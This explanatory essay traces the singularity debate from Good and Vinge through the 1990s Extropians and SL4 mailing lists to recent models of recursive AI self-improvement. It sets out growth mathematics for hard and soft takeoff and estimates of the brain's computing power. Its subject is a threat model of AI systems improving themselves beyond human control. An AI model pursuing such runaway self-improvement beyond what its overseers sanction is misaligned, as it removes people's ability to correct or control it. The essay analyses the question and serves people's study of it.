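# How much computing power a fast AI takeoff would need: the early singularity debate and what has been learned since

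## What were the early singularity discussions arguing about?

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of minds more capable than human ones, followed by change that people can no longer predict. From the mid-1990s, a loose group of programmers, economists, scientists and science-fiction writers argued about it by email. Many of them assumed that machines would one day match people, but they disagreed about what would happen next. A machine that can do research can help design better machines, which can then continue the work. Some members of the group thought this loop would produce runaway growth within days, while others expected growth that was fast but of a familiar kind. This disagreement rested on a more practical one about how much computing power the loop would need and whether the world already had it.

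### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

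If one accepts the definition, it is hard to dispute the first step, that the second machine can be better than the first. But the argument does not establish how much better it would be, how long the design work would take, or how much computing power that work would use. Even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. For example, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, halving each time, never total more than 20. Good's "explosion" therefore needs a further premise about the size and timing of the steps, and most of the later debate was about that premise.

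In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. He described four routes to such intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the biological route depend on better hardware.

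Vinge expected the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. People can run the test in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. He expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers responsible for it, and he asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

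The essay also describes a scenario with some very powerful computers but no runaway. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because nobody would have managed to automate the design work that further progress needs.

### The mailing lists

Most of the argument took place on the Extropians email list, which the Extropy Institute, an organisation of technological optimists, started in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the list's notable members. The list was a place for speculation. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, admired it at its best but recorded three of its members' standing complaints: there was too little about what to do now, nobody had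 the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor.

Of the four people who matter most here, Vinge supplied the concept. Robin Hanson, an economist who in 1998 was a health policy scholar at Berkeley, wanted the claims stated so that they could be checked against the record of economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer with a secondary background in cognitive science, believed he could build the machine himself if he had enough computing power and a large project behind him. Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the list, supposed that connected computers and their software would begin to improve themselves without further help once they reached some critical mass.

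In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson explained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that no single claim was properly examined. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could also join an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Those Hanson invited included Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, Clemmensen and Good, who originated the argument, but neither Good nor Clemmensen was among the thirteen.

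The exchange narrowed Vinge's claim, though not in the way Hanson had hoped. Vinge reduced it to two propositions: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for some years, and that the progress that follows would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither proposition concerns speed, and Vinge considered a very fast transition a plausible side effect.

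In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, Hanson complained that Vinge's singularity had turned out to mean only that big changes will come once there are superhumans. He said Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but would not elaborate on or defend them. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid change, but his reason was an analogy with evolution that didn't show how rapid the change would be.

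Yudkowsky offered his own diagnosis on the list, in a parody of the King James Bible. In it, each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees a breakdown of models, the economist sees one more revolution at a rapid but knowable pace, and Yudkowsky, the "cognitive engineer", sees the triumph of intelligence over every rule. The parody ends, "And they are still debating." His diagnosis of why the discussion went in circles seems about right, because the disputants rarely shared a quantity they could have measured.

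A second mailing list, SL4, took up the subject in 2000. Yudkowsky had already opened a restricted offshoot of the Extropians list in April 1999 for people with practical projects, and had sent futuristic debate back to the parent list. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000 and explains the name as "Shock Level Four". The list covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism (the project of using technology to go beyond human limits) and risks to humanity's survival. It was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky became a research fellow there. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their disagreement in late 2008, in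 a debate on Hanson's blog.

### Self-improvement and takeoff

A *self-improving system* is one, wholly or partly a machine, that makes itself more capable. Damien Sullivan, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, pointed out on the list that engineers already use one generation of chips to design the next, so chip C0 helps to design the faster C1, which helps to design C2. People and chips together therefore make up a self-improving system, and it had been running for years without any explosion.

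Yudkowsky imagined a more self-contained process, in which a *seed AI* would redesign itself up to and beyond human ability. In the notice that became Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. It need not start out as clever as a person, but it must be good enough at programming to start improving itself.

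*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level machine ability to far beyond it. A *hard*, or fast, takeoff lasts hours to months, while a *soft*, or slow, takeoff spreads over years or decades and has visible intermediate stages. In a post of 16 September 1998, Vinge sorted the possible futures into three: the singularity does not happen (or nobody recognises it), there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. He gave no durations for the two terms in that post, and individual authors used their own. Two days later, Yudkowsky allowed between one hour and one year from the first machine with better-than-human scientific ability to the singularity.

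In the same post, Vinge connected these shapes with the different routes. He saw a high possibility that AI proper would lead to a hard takeoff. He thought improving human minds with computers might develop slowly at first and then explosively. The gentlest case was "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines together already form a kind of superorganism. He mentioned that someone at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had happened centuries ago.

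### Three ways to grow

Most confusion about "explosive" growth comes from mixing up three patterns. *Linear growth* adds the same amount in every period. *Exponential growth* has a constant doubling time. In a *finite-time singularity*, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. In the table, each pattern starts at a computing speed of 1 and reaches 2 after two years.

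| Year | Linear: adds 1 every two years | Exponential: doubles every two years | Finite-time singularity: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no value |

The last column follows the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. Its doubling times are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and their total never passes four years. After one year this curve is the lowest of the three, so someone who looked only at early levels would have picked the wrong one as dangerous.

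In Yudkowsky's series, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AIs running on those computers take over the research. After one doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. When Hanson pressed him on the series in September 1998, Yudkowsky answered that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback. He said it was not plausible as a scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming that the original doubling time would continue forever. He also thought it was too cautious, because it included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

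Nobody in the debate was defending a literal infinity. Vinge denied that his singularity implied one and conceded that the word was misleading. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. A letter that Yudkowsky (2001) reposted to answer the question "What is the singularity?" explains how the infinities crept back in. People kept finding graphs, of all kinds of things, that shot upwards on some date. The letter's example was world population, which a curve that goes to infinity in 2029 fitted much better than an exponential did. Such a formula implies that the trend must break before a certain date, but it doesn't predict what will happen on that date.

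The debate was about whether doubling times would shrink and, if so, for how long. Sullivan accepted that computers would take over more and more of the design work, but did not see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Vinge's 1993 phrase "exponential runaway" blurs this distinction.

### Measuring computing power

People in the debate measured computing speed in *operations per second*, where an operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Older sources often use *MIPS*, or millions of instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, a 1,000 MIPS machine performs a billion operations per second.

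Estimates of the human brain's computing power differed by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where participants tried to estimate how far the hardware of the day fell short of the brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand. The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected the gap was as much as ten orders of magnitude. If computing speed doubles every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude would take about 20 years to close and a gap of ten would take about 66.

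Operations per second also measure only speed, which is just one part of ability. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

### The points in dispute

One dispute was over how much computation a self-improving system needs. Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so success would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that he could manage with much less computing power than a brain has, given a substantial fraction of the Internet of the time.

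Another argument was over how many machines it would take to supply that much computing power. A million billion operations per second could come from one enormous computer, or from a million ordinary ones that each do a billion, if the work can be divided among them and the connections between them are fast enough. Clemmensen's critical mass was a claim about this number of machines, and so, less precisely, was Vinge's picture of a network that wakes up.

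They also disagreed about how sudden the change would be, which depends a good deal on the answers to the other two questions. If the necessary machines already exist when the software first works (a *resource overhang*), the new system can spread onto them at once. If they still have to be built, the speed of the change depends on how fast factories can make them. Vinge expected the transition to be extremely fast, but he said that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it.

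## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade out?

In September 1998, Hanson asked Yudkowsky on the Extropians list why a seed AI working alone would find a very long run of easy, large improvements to its own design. People and economies have been improving themselves for a long time, he argued, mostly by piling up small gains, and they tend to take the easy, valuable ones first. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September that the outcome depended on whether each gain in intelligence made the system efficient enough to reach the next. He expected a seed AI to either race ahead or get stuck, because he thought a balance between the two was unlikely. He expected any slow, steady improvement to come from people changing its code or adding computers.

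### Improvements that lead to further improvements

Yudkowsky's condition can be expressed using *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. The first improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total, including the first, is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 improvements for *k* = 0.5, 10 for *k* = 0.9, and 100 for *k* = 0.99. If *k* is 1, each round is as big as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If *k* is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before.

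Yudkowsky later borrowed this *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway) quotes his comparison of *k* = 0.9994 with *k* = 1.0006. One fission leads to a total of about 1,667 before the chain dies out at the lower value, but there is no limit at the higher one. The two values differ by roughly one part in a thousand, so a small change to a self-improving system could have a very large effect.

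But *k* doesn't measure how long each round takes. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of fissions per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. In the physicist Enrico Fermi's experiment, that doubling took only two minutes because each round was so short. *Why AI may not foom* objects that it hardly makes sense to apply that time scale to AI. The objection is fair, because a runaway with *k* above 1 could still take centuries.

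*k* also doesn't have to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out. Each round produces more improvements than the last until *k* falls to 1, then the rounds shrink, and the process ends after about 27 improvements in total. Hanson's point about easy gains is therefore compatible with a runaway starting, but it is a reason to expect the runaway to stop.

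Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI was a special case because it would improve the system doing the improving, whereas evolution had improved something other than itself, the human brain. He concluded that the history of human progress was a poor guide. The distinction is real, but it does not determine the value of *k*, and he admitted that he was guessing about where the first bottleneck would come.

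### How long each doubling takes

The halving series in Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" provides the missing timescale. In the passage that Hanson quoted on 18 September, the series begins around 2035, when computers reach human equivalence at the old rate of progress. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years.

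More generally, suppose the first doubling takes *T* years and each later one takes *f* times as long as the one before it. If *f* is below 1, all the doublings together take *T*/(1 − *f*) years. The table uses *T* = 2.

| *f* | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 13 years | 17.6 years | 20 years |
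| 1 | 20 years | 40 years | never |
| 1.2 | 52 years | 373 years | never |

With *f* = 0.9, the first two doublings take 2 years and 1.8 years. Someone timing them could easily mistake the difference for noise, but the formula reaches infinity 20 years after the start. With *f* = 1.2, growth never stops, but a millionfold gain takes almost four centuries.

So self-improvement can fade out in two ways. If *k* is below 1, the improvements stop. If *f* is above 1, they continue at longer and longer intervals, because the machines keep working even as the work gets harder. Yudkowsky leaves out this second case when he presents a choice between racing ahead and getting stuck.

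### Returns to research

The value of *f* depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. The returns to research, *r*, measure how fast it gets harder. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If *r* = 1, total effort must double for efficiency to double, so each doubling costs twice as much work as the last. For any other value, it costs 2^(1/*r*) times as much. Meanwhile, a doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. If research speed is proportional to efficiency, the work then goes twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

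*f* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

With *r* = 2, *f* is about 0.71, and growth that starts with a two-year doubling reaches infinity after about 6.8 years. With *r* = 1, *f* is 1 and every doubling takes two years. With *r* = 0.5, *f* is 2, so growth is linear. The doublings take 2, 4, 8, 16 years and so on, and the first ten take 2,046 years in total.

*Why AI may not foom* reaches the same dividing line by sorting possible improvements into tiers that each double software quality. Growth has a steady doubling time if each tier is twice as hard as the one before. It speeds up if the difficulty less than doubles from tier to tier, and slows down if the difficulty more than doubles.

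Under this formula, the original halving series is an extreme case. For *f* to equal 0.5, 1/*r* must be zero, so *r* must be infinite, which means that no doubling ever takes more work than the last. Any finite *r* gives a larger *f*, although an *r* of 2 is still enough for a runaway.

All this assumes that research speed keeps up with efficiency. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the working day looking through code. A tool that cut this time to zero would make the programmer only about 5 per cent faster. The assumption also ignores the compute bottleneck, in which research slows because there are too few computers to run experiments.

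Steady exponential growth isn't necessarily fast, either. The same essay describes a hypothetical machine in 2080 that equals all the world's AI researchers combined and whose software embodies 80 years of their work. The software improves by 1.25 per cent a year (one year's work added to 80), so it takes about 55 years to double in quality (the essay gives 58). This result depends on measuring quality in years of past work. If the researchers had been doubling the software's efficiency every two years, a machine that matched them would start at that pace.

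### Hanson's objections

Hanson called the halving series the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, he considered two readings of it. The speed of hardware progress might be proportional to all of humanity's thinking, including thinking done by computers, or only to the thinking that goes into hardware research.

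On the first reading, hardware should have been improving for as long as humanity was growing, but computers did not exist for most of that time. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware doubling times. Hanson also wondered why the model included human thought but not the computation in animals' brains.

The second reading was little more plausible. Over the previous half-century, hardware doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time, or that putting lots of people into computer research in 1700 would have achieved much.

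These objections defeat the literal series, in which twice the research means half the doubling time, but they don't rule out a runaway. Suppose chip speeds double every two years while total research effort doubles every ten. Then *r*, applied to chips instead of software, is 5, because chip speed doubles five times for each doubling of effort. This gives an *f* of about 0.57, and chip speeds would reach infinity in about 4.7 years if computers took over the research. If research effort also doubled every two years, *r* would be 1 and growth would stay exponential. Hanson was right to ask whether anyone had figures for the number of researchers, because *r* depends on how fast research effort grows.

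Evidence about how the number of researchers affects progress could also understate what faster machines would do. Ten thousand people may duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, while one person thinking a hundred times faster avoids both problems.

Yudkowsky, who had meant the series only as an illustration, called it a "least-case argument". He said that anyone who accepts that a billion years of progress would make the world unrecognisable has accepted the possibility and disagrees only about speed. Once machines can speed up progress, a billion years of thinking need not take a billion calendar years. He expected nanotechnology, quantum computing and self-optimisation to produce sharp spikes long before the series ended.

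He also said that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up" and tends to push things to extremes. But a loop with *k* = 0.9 is positive feedback too, and its total gain levels off at ten times the first gain. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky had claimed smarter machines would speed things up even more than faster ones without saying what "quality" of thought scales with, which left little to discuss.

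### Using computers and running on them

Ten years later the argument resumed over a version of Sullivan's point that engineers already use chips to design better chips. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, replied with an investment analogy. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the interest. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, his holdings and the interest both grow by 4 per cent a year. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, is like the first bond when it optimises itself, because it gets faster once and then stops improving.

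Yudkowsky proposed telling these cases apart by adding something to the accumulated stock and seeing whether the rate of growth changes. He imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel only computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 19 with the older computers and fall to 17 with the newer ones. He concluded that computers help chip designers, but that their speed doesn't limit the research very much.

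A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and that the cost would still be a small part of its budget. Neither had measurements, and Yudkowsky said he would accept correction from anyone who worked at Intel.

He then imagined that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. After six further doublings of chip speed, they think 64 times as fast, and growth measured by the calendar is 64 times as fast as well. If *y* is the total time the engineers have experienced and chip speed doubles at regular intervals of that time, then, leaving out the constants,

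d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*.

The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), reaches infinity at the date *C*. This is the halving series again, written as a continuous curve.

Unlike the 1998 version, it allows for setbacks. If chip design stagnates for ten years of the engineers' own time while they run at 64 times human speed, the delay lasts only 57 days on the calendar. This works only if the factories, robots and sensors speed up too. If building a factory still took two calendar years, the engineers would wait 128 of their own years for it. Yudkowsky said that if sensors and manipulators were the limit, the equation should track progress in those instead.

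He called the scenario unrealistic, partly because it made minds faster without making them smarter. Hanson said the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs would not take off, so the two disagreed mainly about whether some AI would be an exception.

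### Solomonoff and the formal models

The idea was in print well before the mailing lists took it up. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff estimated dates for a series of milestones, including a self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045, and asked what would happen once machines worked alongside computer scientists.

In his model, the research community consists of a fixed number of people and a growing number of machines. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at the start, and its doubling time shrinks in proportion as the community grows. A steady flow of money buys more machines, which join the community and make the next machines cheaper. If *C* is the size of the community and *x* is computing power per dollar, both starting at 1, then

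d*C*/d*t* = *R* × *x*, and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *C*.

Here *A* is ln(2)/4, or about 0.173, and *R* is the rate of spending. An *R* of 1 means a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research ability as the whole original community has. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists times to infinity of 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Solving the equations directly gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

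A hundredfold cut in spending thus makes the wait less than five times as long. Spending matters this little because the model assumes that doubling the community halves the doubling time, an assumption Hanson later attacked. The wait is also measured from the point when machines are close to human ability in research, so the model doesn't predict when they will reach that point.

Sandberg reviewed a family of such models, and in most of them the pattern of growth depends on a single power. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its level raised to that power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, a smaller power gives slower growth, and a larger power makes knowledge infinite at a finite date. If *r* is the returns to research, the power is 2 − 1/*r*, so *r* = 2 gives a power of 1.5, *r* = 1 gives 1, and *r* = 0.5 gives 0, which means linear growth.

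Some economists chose equations that exclude the explosive case, arguing that nobody can have infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thought they dismissed it too quickly, because a formula may describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the end, when factors it leaves out become important.

World population is an example of this. In Kremer's growth model, which Sandberg describes, larger populations produce more inventions, which in turn support larger populations. This feedback was strong enough to shorten doubling times over a long period, and a curve heading to infinity fitted the record well until about 1970. Population then stopped following the curve as people began having fewer children.

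Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about accelerating technology, suggested a milder formula. If a network has *n* users and is worth log *n* to each of them, its total value is *n* log *n*. Knowledge that grows at this rate falls between the exponential and the finite-time singularity, because its doubling time keeps shrinking but it stays finite at every date.

In Hanson's own model of machine intelligence, the economy comes to double in months instead of years, even though the model doesn't assume that technological progress itself speeds up. Machines at first make human workers more productive, then replace them as the machines get cheaper. Growth speeds up because factories can produce machine workers as fast as demand requires, while people take years to grow up. The change from a human-dominated economy takes a few years.

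### The time needed for one round

Most of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain went straight back into research. In practice, somebody must train a model, test it and deploy it before it can contribute to further research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time* and shows that it changes the conditions for a runaway.

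He argues that each round of self-improvement adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, however large each gain is.

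If no round in the halving series can take less than three months, the first round takes two years, the next three take 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round takes three months. Each round doubles capability.

| Years since start | Rounds keep halving | No round under three months | Every round takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 5.7 |
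| 6 | no value | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | no value | about 537 million | 32 |

With the floor, the curve no longer reaches infinity and becomes exponential, but it still rises sixteenfold every year. Keeping the number finite would do little to reassure anyone worried about losing control of such a system.

Growth can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Suppose every round takes three months, but the first round doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After eight rounds, or two years, capability is about 69 billion times its starting level. The doubling time has fallen from three months to 11 days and keeps falling, but capability is still finite on every future date. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to identify a finite-time singularity, because the rounds must get shorter too.

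The time per round need not shrink by a constant factor. The roboticist Moravec worked on equations for this case. If the machines of round *n* are *n* times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If they are *n*² times as fast, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. In that case, under Ord's result, capability can become infinite even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

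The answer then depends on how short a round could become. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Yudkowsky's seed AI, which rewrites its own source code, would be near the short end. Ord thinks the very short loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, because they cover so little of what makes an AI good at research. This is a judgement about engineering that his mathematics doesn't establish, and a defender of the seed AI would have to dispute it.

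If he is right, an explosion would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as machines shortened the rounds. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the system approached some ceiling. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up that didn't change the shape of the curve would produce a decade of progress each year.

Whether returns seem to diminish also depends on how progress is measured. Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy found that the best chess programs gained rating points almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially. Measured in rating points, this looks like a strong case of diminishing returns. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, and that the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning.

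Models built on *r* avoid some of this trouble by measuring computational efficiency, which has a natural unit. But they describe growth in the amount of AI labour, and even many fast AI researchers may still lack some ability that people have.

### Acceleration that ends

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of research and the delay in one model. Its central quantity, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, is the boost that better AI gives to further research divided by the rate at which that research gets harder. The boost includes only what survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. A small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

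This is the modern form of Yudkowsky's 1998 condition, and it closely matches the returns to research. When research speed is exactly proportional to efficiency, Burtsev's number equals *r*, so its threshold of 1 also separates shrinking doubling times from lengthening ones.

In the model, more money and more researchers speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress is not evidence of a runaway. The delay also limits how fast gains can grow. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can double at most once every six months, however much research happens in between.

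Burtsev then ran the model with five strengths of feedback. Capability is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level ability, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He chose the speed of research so that AGI arrives in 24 years without feedback, in line with expert surveys. The peak values in the table follow from his formulas.

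| Strength of feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates have very little value as forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose values to show different kinds of behaviour. The pattern is more useful. Feedback too weak to amplify itself still shortens the second stage by almost 20 years. In the third row, the number rises barely above 1 and drops back before AGI arrives, but the system keeps the lead it gained. Even the strongest feedback fades near the limit, where improvements become too hard to find. A new approach to AI could move the limit and start another burst.

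Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that growth is social, since a whole economy improves together and no single creature improves itself. In Burtsev's model, the self-improving system can also be a whole research community, in which no single machine has to be a seed AI. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain a runaway alone, but together they have a number of 1.1, so they could sustain one jointly. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations that are all below 1 share improvements freely and get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for more secretive laboratories with stronger self-improvement loops of their own.

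## How much computation would one self-improving system need?

The growth formulas start with a machine that can already do research and leave out how much computing power it needs. In the 1990s, humans were the only working example of a general researcher, so people who tried to quantify the requirement estimated how much computation a brain does and assumed that a machine would need about as much.

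### The brain as a yardstick

This was not the usual view in AI. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to give a computer stereo vision. AI researchers' computers then ran at about 1 MIPS, far too slow for stereo vision in real time. He reasoned that a computer too slow for that one function was nowhere near able to do the job of a whole nervous system.

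Moravec's best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts with the retina, nervous tissue whose work robot vision programs can imitate. He describes the retina as having about a million output fibres, each reporting edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each report, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

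The last step is the shakiest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres could then be as little as 30,000 times as large. He scaled by volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, which is a sensible reason. But his paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, and scaling by neuron count would have lowered the result by a factor of 100, to 10^12.

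Moravec offered two checks on his figure. The first was the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It processed moves like a 3 million MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at a thirtieth of its full efficiency when it played chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a different guess would have led to a different estimate from the same match. The second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have generally had about one megabyte for each MIPS, which implies a speed of about 100 million MIPS for the brain. This closely matches Moravec's estimate, but it depends on the guess of one byte per synapse.

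Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate. For the upper one, he assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, with 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17, although his forecast dates fit the unrounded number better. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher. It might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so much of the activity may be redundant.

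In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used the same method, assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He described his assumptions as conservatively high.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | 10^12 |
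| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Count of connections and their speed | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom's upper figure, 1998 | Count of synapses, signals and bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Bostrom's postscript, 2005 | Detailed simulation of each neuron | 2 × 10^19 |

Moravec's figures rose less neatly than the table suggests. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he allowed 30 million MIPS for a robot with human-scale abilities, which is between his second and third estimates. The last row comes from the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail at 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^20 operations per second, so Bostrom either assumed fewer neurons or made a tenfold error.

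The methods give different results because counting synapses estimates the computation needed to copy the brain's mechanism, while Moravec's method estimates the computation needed to do the same job by other means. His figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate one. He assumed very efficient programs that would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at a time.

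The disagreement affected forecast dates less than one might expect. Going from 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^17 takes about eleven doublings, or 17 years if computers double in speed every 18 months. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He was right about the first date, as IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005. He noted in his postscript that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

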